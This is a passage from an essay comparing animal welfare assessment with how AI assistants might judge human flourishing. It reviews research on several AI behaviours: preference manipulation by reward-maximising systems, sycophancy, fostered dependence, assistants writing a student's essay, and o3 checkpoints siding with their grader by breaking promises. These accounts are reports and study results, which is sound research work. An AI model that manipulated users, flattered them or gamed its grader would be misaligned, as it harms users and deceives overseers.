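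Cortisol also rose, from about 18 to 34, in four horses that did not crib-bite, so the strap itself may be stressful. The rise in cortisol therefore does not establish that the strap deprived crib-biting horses of a way to cope. McBride and Cuddeford cite an earlier experiment in which cortisol did not change when researchers removed the surfaces that horses could grip. However, in five horses that crib-bit or weaved, cortisol was highest just before a bout and more than a third lower 40 minutes after it began. The behaviour may have brought relief, or the hormone may have been about to fall anyway.

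The strap probably did not remove the urge to crib-bite. Nearly 90% of the remaining crib-biting happened within half an hour of the horses' two main meals, when the urge seems to be strongest. An owner who saw a quiet horse for the rest of the day might have thought the strap had solved the problem.

### The blind hens

Hens in large flocks often peck out one another's feathers, and sometimes peck one another to death. In 1985 Ali and Cheng described hens with a mutation that makes them blind from hatching. These hens did not peck feathers, and they laid more eggs on less food than sighted hens. Ali and Cheng thought such birds might have a place on commercial farms.

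Philosophers took up the idea, though breeders did not. Paul Thompson called it the "blind chicken problem" in *The Opposite of Human Enhancement* (2008). His slides for *Are Blind Chickens the Answer?* extend the label to any use of genetics that relieves birds' stress by reducing their senses, eliminating their drives or altering their typical behaviour.

The British veterinary scientist John Webster has used blind hens to argue against utilitarianism and other views on which only welfare matters in how we treat animals. Sandøe, Hocking and colleagues (2014), in *The Blind Hens' Challenge*, set out his argument in steps, using the feelings account of welfare:

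1. If only welfare matters, any change to farm animals that raises their welfare is better than the way farmers treat them now.
2. Breeding hens to be blind would raise their welfare.
3. But breeding hens to be blind would not be better than the way farmers treat them now.
4. So welfare is not all that matters.

Most people find the idea of blind hens repellent, which makes the third premise attractive. Sandøe and colleagues reply that widespread disgust does not show that something is wrong. They add that an option can be better than current practice without being right. Some people think this of larger cages with perches and nests, which may be the least bad housing available but could delay better housing. Someone who cares only about welfare can therefore oppose breeding blind hens if doing so would probably delay better housing.

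Sandøe and colleagues also dispute the second premise. Several of them worked on a study of blind chickens or on its unpublished follow-up. *Investigating the importance of vision in poultry* (Collins, Forkman and colleagues, 2011) compared 20 genetically blind chicks with 20 sighted ones. The blind birds grouped together less and were less likely to do the same thing at the same time. They walked in circles, pecked at the air and bumped into one another. Adults blind from hatching spent 8% of their time pecking at their surroundings, compared with 21% for sighted hens. Blind chicks had trouble finding food and weighed less from two weeks of age. In the follow-up, nearly 30% of one blind strain died in the first two weeks, compared with 4% of the sighted chicks.

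These results are good evidence that blindness harms chickens, but they do not show whether blind hens would fare better than sighted ones in a crowded shed. In Ali and Cheng's experiment, the sighted hens may have been pecking one another badly, which would have made the blind hens seem to be doing well by comparison. The sighted birds in the later studies were in better condition. A farmer with a severe pecking problem would need to compare blind and sighted hens in the kind of shed the farmer uses.

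On the feelings account, blind hens would have better welfare than sighted hens if they felt better overall. A hen that isn't pecked has fewer wounds, so blindness does more than hide distress. But a blind hen may still want company and be less able to find it, so she may feel less pain but more frustration. Sandøe and colleagues think it very implausible that blindness removes this social need.

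On the functioning account, the hen's welfare is mixed. She has intact feathers and lays well, but her eyes do not work. Ali and Cheng's blind birds also had poor fertility, because the males struggled to mate. Someone who judged functioning by egg production could reach the opposite verdict from someone who counted working organs.

On the natural-living account, a blind hen does not seem to flourish, because it cannot do much of what hens do. The American philosopher Bernard Rollin holds that we should respect an animal's *telos*, or nature, but sees nothing wrong with changing that nature if the animal will be happier and nobody else is harmed. On his view, a hen from a blind strain has a different nature, and we should satisfy the interests that come with it.

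A defender of natural living could reply that the right standard for a blind hen is the jungle fowl from which chickens descend. Sandøe and colleagues object that this makes something matter morally even though it does not matter to the hen. They contrast her with a neutered cat, which has at least lost an ability it once had, whereas she never had sight.

It is also odd to say that breeding improves the hens' welfare, because if the farmer had not chosen the blind strain, different hens would have hatched. No hen becomes better off, so the farmer can claim only that one flock fares better than another would have. For the same reason, it is hard to argue that someone violated a blind hen's rights by taking away her sight.

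If welfare consists in getting what one wants, removing wants looks even more attractive. Dawkins's definition adds health but still partly has this problem, because a healthy hen with very few wants could easily have them all met. The feelings account can at least count the pleasures she has lost, but it has trouble with another of Webster's examples, pigs engineered to lack awareness. Such pigs would not suffer, but on the feelings account they would have no welfare to improve.

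Sandøe and colleagues conclude that if altering animals really made them feel better, and no better alternative were available, those who object would have to explain why. This is persuasive if the crowding in a shed cannot be changed. But the crowding is often the carer's own choice, and a carer who can breed quieter animals has less reason to reconsider it.

### When people come to want less

People can come to want less without anyone breeding them to do so. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discussed the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He called such preferences adaptive. They form without the person noticing, to reduce the tension of wanting something out of reach. Elster distinguished them from preferences that people deliberately shape to fit what they can have, and from those they form by trying the alternatives.

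The economist Amartya Sen argued that satisfaction is a poor measure of how well deprived people live, because people adapt to deprivation. Someone with no hope of improvement may learn to take pleasure in small mercies. One of his examples was a 1944 survey in Singur, near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. Widows were generally among the most deprived people in the region, yet only about one in forty described her health as poor or indifferent, compared with nearly half of the widowers. An official who allocated medical care by complaints would have sent most of it to the men.

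In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable supply of clean water. They seemed not to be angry about this until a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation. Then they began to demand water, electricity and a health visitor. A satisfaction survey might have made the programme look like a failure. Sen and Nussbaum propose asking instead about capabilities, meaning what people are able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in politics.

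The same idea also appears in AI research. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, cite feminist and critical race scholars who hold that we cannot take preferences about work, care or obedience at face value under structural inequality. They also note that public health services try to change people's desire to smoke, and that many people consider this legitimate.

But calling a preference adaptive can become an excuse for overriding it. An official can cite a woman's complaints about her life as proof that something is wrong, but dismiss her contentment as adaptation, so that nothing she says could count against the official's opinion.

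The philosopher Uma Narayan made a related objection in 2002, using the example of women in a Sufi community in Delhi who lived in seclusion and wore the veil. They could describe the discomfort and restricted movement, and also the standing they would lose by giving up these practices. Narayan saw their choice as a bargain made under constraint by people who understood its terms. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argued in 2009 that people who dismiss disabled people's satisfaction as adaptive often assume what is in dispute, that disability makes life worse.

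Sen's evidence is a reason to doubt that satisfaction shows all is well, but it doesn't justify acting against what someone wants. Nussbaum proposes giving people more options and leaving them free to decline. A woman who can eat well, for example, may still choose to fast. New options can also test a preference. Hens from battery cages began to choose an outdoor run after they had tried it. The test is less reliable with people if whoever offers the new option also influences what they think of it.

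### Scoring a system on the satisfaction it produces

Developers often train AI systems to produce what people click on or rate highly. A system that can change people's preferences may score higher by doing so than by serving the preferences they already have. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example.

At each step, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories at first, so he scores the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, the total after *n* steps of conspiracy theories is:

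−100 + 100 × (*n* − 1) = 100 × (*n* − 2)

| Number of steps | Total, as Bob scores each step at the time | Total, by Bob's original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 |

Over three or more steps, a system that maximises the total of the scores Bob gives at each step does best by changing him. Nobody has to design it to manipulate him, because changing him raises the total. Recommender systems that learn by trial and error to maximise clicks over time have a similar structure, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

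Carroll and colleagues also describe a woman called Alice who asks an assistant to help her eat healthily. If developers train the assistant to maximise her later satisfaction, it may learn to soothe her worries about her health, because that works better than continually encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then be satisfied with fast food, much as a sow without the urge to root might be satisfied with her stall.

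Two papers apply this concern to current assistants. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that personalised assistants often treat a user's current preferences as a fixed target, and cites work showing that recommender systems gain an incentive to shift users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) favours personalisation but warns of "preference laundering", in which users come to hold a system's objectives as their own wishes after long use.

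These are arguments about incentives, but there is also experimental evidence that AI can change what people want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make versions that ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

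At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who used the relationship-seeking versions felt sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 points on average, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological and social health.

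The effects were modest, and sadness rose mainly in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access. The researchers set the model's warmth, so the experiment does not show a system learning to create attachment. The results still suggest that developers should be careful about what they reward. Ratings after a first conversation would favour the warmer versions and overstate how much people go on liking them, and a measure of how much people want to return could rise as their enjoyment falls.

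One possible remedy is to judge the system by the person's original preferences. This would protect Bob, but it could trap people in preferences they would otherwise outgrow. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot whose user, Charlie, at first approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. A chatbot that maximised his initial approval might encourage those patterns even after he would have begun to question them.

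We can't tell from the scores alone which changes are bad. Suppose Bob were a child who hated piano practice, and a few lessons taught him to love it. The scores could be the same, yet many people would approve of the lessons. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences should count, and find that each either permits unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. The strictest rule lets the system influence someone only if every version of that person would rate the result at least as highly as if the system had done nothing. In Bob's case, the only option this rule allows is to do nothing.

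Kanwal and Tran propose that developers measure and limit a system's influence on people's preferences. They want any changes to be coherent, well informed, free from manipulation, and acceptable to those people on reflection. These criteria describe the aim better than a satisfaction score does, but a system that can change what people like might also change what they accept on reflection.

People may notice the influence and resist it. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes ignore recommendations to protect their own preferences. Under certain conditions in the model, the recommendations eventually stop directly affecting these users' opinions. This protection depends on users knowing their own preferences and noticing when a system is changing them.

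## How AI systems assess human flourishing

An AI assistant that talks with someone for months builds a long but narrow record of them. It may keep every message, including what they say about their job, family and health. The company that runs it can log how often they return and how long they stay, and software can estimate their mood from their wording. Some people rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and some connect a phone or watch, which adds data on sleep or heart rate.

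All these signals are ambiguous, as a few invented cases show.

| What the system records | If the person's life is going well | If it is going badly |
|---|---|---|
| They return every evening | They are learning Spanish | They have nobody else to talk to |
| They stop coming | They have solved their problem | They are too low to ask for help |
| Their messages become more cheerful | They enjoy their new job | They no longer mention what troubles them |
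| They follow its advice | The advice suits their aims | They have stopped deciding for themselves |

An AI system also can't observe most of a person's life, whereas a zookeeper can at least see whether a tiger ate. If a man asks for help with an apology to his sister, the assistant has the draft but no record of whether he sent it, how she took it, or whether he later wished he had used his own words.

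In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, to find out whether the conversations led people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. Transcripts often don't show what people value or what they did next, so the researchers mostly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause such harm.

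### When people like an assistant that does not help them

Ratings are easy to collect, and developers often train on them. In a common method, a "preference model" learns to predict which answers people will favour, and its predictions are then used as the reward for training the assistant. This assumes that people usually favour what is good for them, just as a preference test on hens assumes that hens do.

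Flattery is a good test of that assumption. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to one of four groups for three weeks. Three groups discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. One AI agreed with the person's views, one stayed neutral and offered several perspectives, and one challenged the person's views. The fourth group had no AI.

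Compared with people who had the neutral AI, those with the agreeable AI felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the AI kept no memory of earlier conversations. The table shows the differences between the two groups in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Agreeable AI compared with neutral AI | Statistically significant? |
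|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Gap between wanting advice from friends and family and wanting it from the AI | 0.19 smaller | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |

The loss of satisfaction was small, with averages of 5.51 and 5.70 on a seven-point scale, and people saw no less of their friends. The researchers had labelled the satisfaction measure as exploratory in advance. Because the main comparison was with a neutral AI, the result does not show that people would have been more satisfied without any AI.

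Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that effortless understanding from an AI raises the standard by which people judge their friends. Participants who used the neutral AI felt 0.56 points more understood by people than by the AI. With the agreeable AI, the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the fall in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment randomised the type of AI, not the gap, so something else could have caused both the narrower gap and the lower satisfaction.

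In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three kinds of AI, without labels, and chose one to continue with. A majority, 54.6%, chose the agreeable one, compared with the third expected by chance, so a company that let its users vote would have released that one. People who chose the agreeable AI were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

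Flattery may also affect how people handle conflict. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people rated a flattering AI's answers as better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again, but became less willing to repair a conflict with someone else. This may be because the flattering answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. But when Ibrahim and colleagues tested 1,099 people after a single conversation about a conflict, flattery did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

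In the Claude conversations, which came from ordinary use, some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and seemed to send the AI's messages word for word. In others, the AI confirmed people's stories of persecution, or declared someone they knew to be "toxic" or "narcissistic". Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting someone's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average.

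People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and they usually rate before they know what happened afterward. Some users later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted for them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues also acknowledge that high ratings may reflect a real wish to let someone else decide. More worryingly, they found that even a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the answer with more potential for harm higher.

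Mood can also be a misleading measure of wellbeing. In the four-week British trial described earlier, Kirk and colleagues asked people how they felt before and after each conversation. The warmer, relationship-seeking versions of the AI improved mood by about 2.5 percentage points more than the colder ones, though this advantage faded over the month. A system that judged itself by people's mood at the end of a chat would have rated warmth as good for them, but questionnaires about depression, anxiety and general wellbeing showed no difference between the two groups at the end of the trial. The estimated difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so any average effect over that period was probably tiny.

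Averages can hide differences between people. About 23% of participants came to like the AI less while growing sadder when conversations ended, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a sign of dependence. Roughly one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version of the AI instead of a cold one. Another 14% of participants liked the AI more over time without growing more attached.

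Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to discuss emotional and personal topics with an AI, and others to discuss British policy debates. After a month, those who had discussed emotional topics had slightly worse emotional health than the policy group, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had used the AI only once suggests that the emotional conversations did no harm and that the policy conversations improved emotional health by about 0.09 standard deviations. This result is less certain because the researchers did not randomly assign people to have either one conversation or a month of them.

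Following an assistant's advice is not proof of benefit either. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in Britain. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later said they had followed its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about this two weeks later, and the figure was still 60% for serious personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. Yet the advice brought no significant long-term gain in wellbeing compared with casual conversation.

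The advice may still have been sound. Someone who leaves a bad job may not feel better within two weeks, and a general question about wellbeing might miss a small improvement in one part of life. People also do not follow AI advice blindly. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people adopted moral advice that came with poor justifications.

It is harder to establish whether heavy chatbot use makes people lonelier. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that some studies have found that chatbots reduce loneliness in the short term. It reports a randomised trial that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned together. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) sets out the trial's questions. The researchers compared text chats with spoken ones, using either a neutral or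 an engaging voice, and personal conversations with other kinds. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. But everyone in the trial used a chatbot, as Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026) point out in *Optimising for Flourishing*, so the trial can show whether one kind of use is worse than another, but not whether people would be less lonely without a chatbot.

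### Measuring the person's life

Several groups have proposed judging AI by how well its users' lives go. In *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, VanderWeele and Teubner (2026) define flourishing as a state in which every aspect of a person's life is good, including their communities and surroundings, though nobody fully attains it. They divide it into six domains: happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. They value the first five for their own sake and financial security as a means to them.

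The measure is a questionnaire in which people answer two questions about their own lives for each domain. Researchers have used it in many countries, and VanderWeele and Teubner suggest using it in randomised trials of particular AI products. Such a trial would measure real people's outcomes, though only as far as their own reports can be trusted. It could detect a loss of friendship or purpose that never came up in a chat.

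VanderWeele and Teubner make firm recommendations but report no trial of their own. They argue that assistants should more often send people back to friends, teachers or counsellors, and should ask after a certain time whether the person would be better off doing something else. They also argue that developers should abandon most or all companion chatbots, because these probably weaken human relationships in the long run. The evidence for abandoning them is thin. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warmth had no clear effect on loneliness and social connection after four weeks, although a month is too short to rule out the slow harm that VanderWeele and Teubner fear.

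In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) distinguish what people prefer from what is good for them. A user may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to understanding. They argue that AI should actively support flourishing as well as avoid harm, and that users and communities should decide what flourishing means for them. They warn that a system could otherwise push everyone towards its makers' values in the name of benevolence.

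They want researchers to follow users over long periods, recording changes in mood and loneliness and also in independence, skill and resilience. Since such studies are slow, they propose some early signs of later flourishing:

- The person feels more autonomous, more competent or more connected to others.
- The person acts less on impulse and more on wishes they endorse on reflection.
- The person completes a task with the AI's help and also becomes better able to do it alone.

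A developer could test the last of these by asking students to write one essay with the assistant and a later one without it. If the system wrote the whole first essay, the student might rate it excellent but be unable to write the second alone. But *Positive Alignment* is a conceptual paper and does not test whether these signs predict how people's lives go. Researchers would have to validate the signs, as they do with goats' ear positions, before using them in place of the long studies.

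Ruan and colleagues argue that surveys are too slow and expensive for companies that are adopting AI quickly, and propose adding indicators that organisations can track in real time. Their six dimensions of wellbeing are physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and "planetary", which concerns the natural world. Possible indicators include sickness absence, household savings, volunteering and time with other people. Many of these would come from records that employers and public services already keep, so nobody would need to ask the people being assessed.

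Such records can be misleading. If more employees use a counselling service, distress may have risen, or the service may have become easier to reach. Ruan and colleagues give a similar example and advise reading the indicators together and in context.

They also propose a way to compare uses of AI, which they call return on flourishing:

return on flourishing = change in flourishing ÷ resources invested

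In their expanded formula, Ruan and colleagues calculate the change by subtracting the earlier score from the later one. Suppose average flourishing rises from 6.0 to 6.4 in offices that adopt an AI system, and from 6.0 to 6.3 in similar offices that do not. By the formula, the system's contribution would be 0.4, but it is probably about 0.1. A zoo makes the same mistake if it credits a puzzle feeder with a fall in pacing that would have happened anyway. Elsewhere in the paper, they do ask for a comparison with what would have happened without the AI, and that comparison matters more than the formula.

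In Ruan and colleagues' framework, gains in one dimension cannot make up for serious losses in another. In their hypothetical example, a company's new AI system raises output by 15% and cuts errors by 12%, but its workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. This might count as a success in an ordinary business case, but under the framework the company would have to redesign the system. Nobody has yet tested the framework on real workers or users, and Ruan and colleagues say it is not ready to serve as an automatic reward for training AI.

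### Scoring the assistant's behaviour

Benchmarks give results quickly because they test how an AI system behaves. The Flourishing AI Benchmark, for example, scores answers to single questions on seven dimensions. Ruan and colleagues explain that it combines the scores with a geometric mean, so that a high score on one dimension does less to offset a low score on another. For scores of 90 and 10, the ordinary average is 50, but the geometric mean is √(90 × 10), or 30. In a first test of 28 models, the weak areas included faith, character and meaning.

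ImpactBench is much larger and tests whole conversations. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, collected criteria from 26 benchmarks, including the Flourishing AI Benchmark, and turned them into 809 measures of behaviour. Of these, 460 concern something helpful that a model should do and 349 something harmful that it should avoid. AI models do most of the work:

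1. A model drafts each measure, such as whether an assistant invites people to weigh a decision for themselves, and human experts review it.
2. A model writes three scenarios for the measure, each with a teenage and an adult version. In one, a learner can't choose between a design course and a programming course.
3. Claude Sonnet 5 plays the learner for up to six exchanges and presses the assistant to choose for them.
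4. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model from OpenAI, reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred.

With ten assistants, this made 809 × 3 × 2 × 10 = 48,540 conversations. The table gives the percentage that passed in some of the areas tested.

| Area | Showed the helpful behaviour | Avoided the harmful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| All areas | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
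| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Agency and purpose | 56.0% | 43.9% |
| Learning and skills | 45.9% | 16.3% |

The assistants were better at giving information than at leaving people room to think. Under pressure, one wrote a student's entire essay and called it "ready to paste in". Another told a user whose sister had not listened well that the assistant was a better outlet than "a flawed human conversation". Only 1.7% of conversations passed the test of whether the assistant avoided inviting the user to come back or keep talking.

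These percentages do not measure how often such things happen in ordinary use, because the simulated user was trying to make the assistant fail. The scoring is also open to dispute. When 19 outside experts reviewed a sample, their majority view matched the AI judge's in 83.3% of cases. But on four measures that several experts scored, pairs of experts agreed only 44% to 73% of the time. In 13 of 33 assessments, experts were unsure whether the conversations properly tested the measure or thought they did not. Every assistant failed every time on one set of measures, about intruding on a user's planning, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues say they need to check the scoring before they blame the assistants.

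Three of the ten assistants also had other roles in the test. Claude Opus 5 drafted the measures, GPT-5.6 Luna judged conversations, including its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, even when it was also the assistant. The three took second, third and fourth place for helpful behaviour. Those places may be deserved, but the ranking would be easier to trust if models outside the group had done this work.

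ImpactBench's main limitation is that it does not measure outcomes for real people. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass a test of supporting independence without making anyone more independent. In animal welfare terms, ImpactBench is an input measure, like the height of a feed trough. Trough height became useful to inspectors only after Tauson had examined hens' necks. The equivalent for ImpactBench would be a trial that randomly assigned people to high-scoring or low-scoring assistants and compared how their lives went.

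### What happens if developers train on the score

Archiwaranguprok and colleagues suggest that developers use results like theirs in training. That would turn a measure into a target and risk proxy failure. An AI system could learn what its grader rewards and aim for that, which could be hard to detect.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's model o3 saved at different points in reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. These versions had received no safety training. A model that aims to serve its developers and one that aims to please the grader behave alike when the developers' wishes match the grader's criteria, so the researchers tested cases where the two conflicted.

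They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then got a coding task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke it.

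| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was already breaking the promise about 87% of the time before it received any documents, so the 9% figure is more revealing. The model kept its promise when the grader supposedly wanted honesty, even though its documents described leaders who wanted the task finished.

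The pattern also appeared in trivial coding choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models sided more with the grader as training went on. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the results changed little. Højmark and colleagues had first tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified the favored party each time.

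These findings concern coding and honesty in unreleased versions of an OpenAI model. The effect varied by task, and no one has shown it in conversations about people's lives. But an assistant trained to raise its flourishing score from a judge like ImpactBench's might learn to add "what matters most to you?" before telling people what to do, because the judge checks for an invitation to reflect. Its score would rise whether or not anyone reflected. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also could not be sure to what extent the models they studied had detected that they were being tested.

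### What developers' researchers say

Researchers at the leading companies describe much of this problem in their own papers. Sharma and colleagues, most of whom work or have worked with Anthropic's data, write that human feedback is still central to training and that most of it captures short-term preferences. They call for systems that "robustly support human autonomy and flourishing". *Positive Alignment*, co-written by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, warns that training on preferences can conflict with users' deeper goals. OpenAI helped run the trial on loneliness and dependence, and its staff co-wrote the study of reward-seeking in its own model.

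These are research papers, so they don't commit any company to withholding an assistant that people enjoy but that does them no good. They also leave open who should define a good life. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover their own values, and that an AI which substitutes its own judgement risks disempowering people, even if the aim is to help them. On their view, an assistant could improve someone's health, income and friendships and still fail them by deciding what they should care about.

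## How far the comparison with animals holds for people

An AI assistant that tries to judge how someone is doing faces some of the same difficulties as a zookeeper, so it may seem obvious that it should take the same precautions. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A person's flourishing is partly hidden from an outside assessor.
2. The signs an AI system sees, such as what a person writes and how often they return, relate to flourishing as an animal's behaviour and choices relate to its welfare.
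3. These signs mislead for reasons that people share with other animals.
4. So an AI system should use the signs with the precautions that animal welfare scientists have learned to take.

### What people can report

Browning (2023), in *Welfare comparisons within and across species*, uses two otters she once worked with, Paddy and Sneezy, to illustrate what an assessor lacks when a being can't speak. Suppose both receive some crayfish, and Paddy's calls and heart rate change twice as much as Sneezy's. These measurements can't show whether Paddy enjoys the crayfish more or Sneezy enjoys it just as much and shows it less. With people, Browning notes, we can also draw on our own experience and on what others tell us about theirs.

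Governments now collect such reports routinely. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, explains how in its *Guidelines on Measuring Subjective Well-being* (2025). By 2023, close to 90% of its members asked representative samples of their people how satisfied they were with life. The answers correlate strongly with some later outcomes, including health, success in education and work, and how people vote. Random answers would not predict these outcomes, though the correlations don't prove that satisfaction causes them.

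The OECD distinguishes between how people feel, how they evaluate their lives, and how worthwhile they feel the things they do are. For the last two, the person's own view is part of what the assessor wants to know.

The guidelines also say that one member of a household should not answer for another. By that standard, all of a keeper's reports about a tiger are proxy answers, and so is an AI system's estimate of someone's wellbeing from their messages.

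Such estimates can look more reliable than they are. *Online and Survey Representations of Well-Being* (2026) compares countries on an online index of flourishing and on the World Values Survey. Each source was internally consistent. For example, countries that scored high on happiness in the online index generally scored low on depression. But the two sources agreed only modestly. Greece looked very happy online but below average in the survey, while Iran and Turkey looked unhappy online but close to average in the survey. National averages can't show how well messages reveal one person's state, but they show that a measure can be internally consistent and still disagree with what people say when asked.

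Flourishing is therefore hidden in people too, though less than in animals. An assessor can learn a great deal by asking people, but their answers are not fully reliable.

### How self-reports mislead

People get used to hardship, and this may change how they rate their own lives. *Feeling Trapped and Optimistic*, a study of ventilator-dependent people with spinal cord injuries, cites earlier work in which people with complete tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) reported life satisfaction close to that of healthy people, or even above it. One explanation is "response shift", in which people revise the standards by which they judge their lives after a drastic change in health. A score of 7 after the injury may then mean something different from a 7 before it. Another possible explanation is that these people have found other things to enjoy and are living well.

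People often adapt only partly. *Quality of life and subjective well-being comparison* reports that people with spinal cord injuries in China were less satisfied than healthy people. Among those with traumatic injuries, 34% were slightly dissatisfied and another 28% were dissatisfied. Replication Index's *Subjective Wellbeing*, a chapter summary on a psychology blog, concludes that people adapt to some changes but not all. It adds that gains can fade because people come to want more, so an unchanged score does not always mean that nothing has improved.

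Some questions lead people to compare themselves with what they are used to. *Livelihoods, well-being, and decision-making among women in the Mid-Himalayan region of Uttarakhand* describes a survey of 580 people in northern India. The women it studied had very little economic autonomy, yet 484 respondents were satisfied or very satisfied with life and only nine were dissatisfied. Nearly 97% said their health was the same as usual or better, but according to the paper, "usual" may mean a physically exhausting routine. Asking about particulars, such as how someone slept or whom they saw this week, helps here, as it did with the pug owners who reported gasping but no breathing problem.

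People also differ in how they use rating scales. In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues gave about 3,350 online respondents calibration questions that should have the same objective answer for everyone. Respondents' use of the scale differed substantially, in ways related to demographic characteristics. As with the two otters, a gap between two groups' happiness scores may therefore partly reflect how each group uses the scale.

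Even if everyone used a scale in the same way, its steps might not be equally large. For example, when the users of two assistants rate their lives from 0 to 10, each step between 6 and 9 might represent half as much improvement as each of the other steps.

| | Answers | Average if all steps are equal | Average if the steps from 6 to 9 are half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | Everyone says 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
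| Assistant B | Half say 4 and half say 9 | 6.5 | 5.75 |

Assistant B looks better if the steps are equal and worse if they are not. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measure how uneven a scale is with this ratio:

unevenness = standard deviation of the step sizes ÷ the largest standard deviation they could have

The ratio is 0 when all steps are equal and 1 when a single step covers the whole range. In the invented example it is only about 0.09, but this is enough to reverse the result.

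In Kaiser and Lepinteur's own experiments, most people treated the steps on a scale as evenly or almost evenly spaced. But when they reanalysed 73 economics papers on wellbeing, they found that about 25% of the results would change direction under at least one plausible spacing. If researchers treated the answers only as rankings, the share would rise to about 60%. These figures show how fragile the results are, not how many are wrong, because Kaiser and Lepinteur searched for a spacing that would reverse each one. More precise estimates were much less likely to change direction.

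The relative sizes of effects were less robust than their direction. Researchers can be fairly confident that unemployment makes people less satisfied, but much less confident about how much extra income would make up for it. The formula for "return on flourishing" relies on these relative sizes.

People's answers also depend on when and how they are asked. *How happy are you?* reports a phone survey in Myanmar that randomly placed questions about happiness at the beginning or the end. People were 7 percentage points more likely to say they were happy when the questions came at the end. The OECD advises asking near the start, and never straight after questions about income, discrimination or anything else that might stir strong feelings or suggest an answer. An assistant that asks how life is going after half an hour of friendly conversation goes against this advice.

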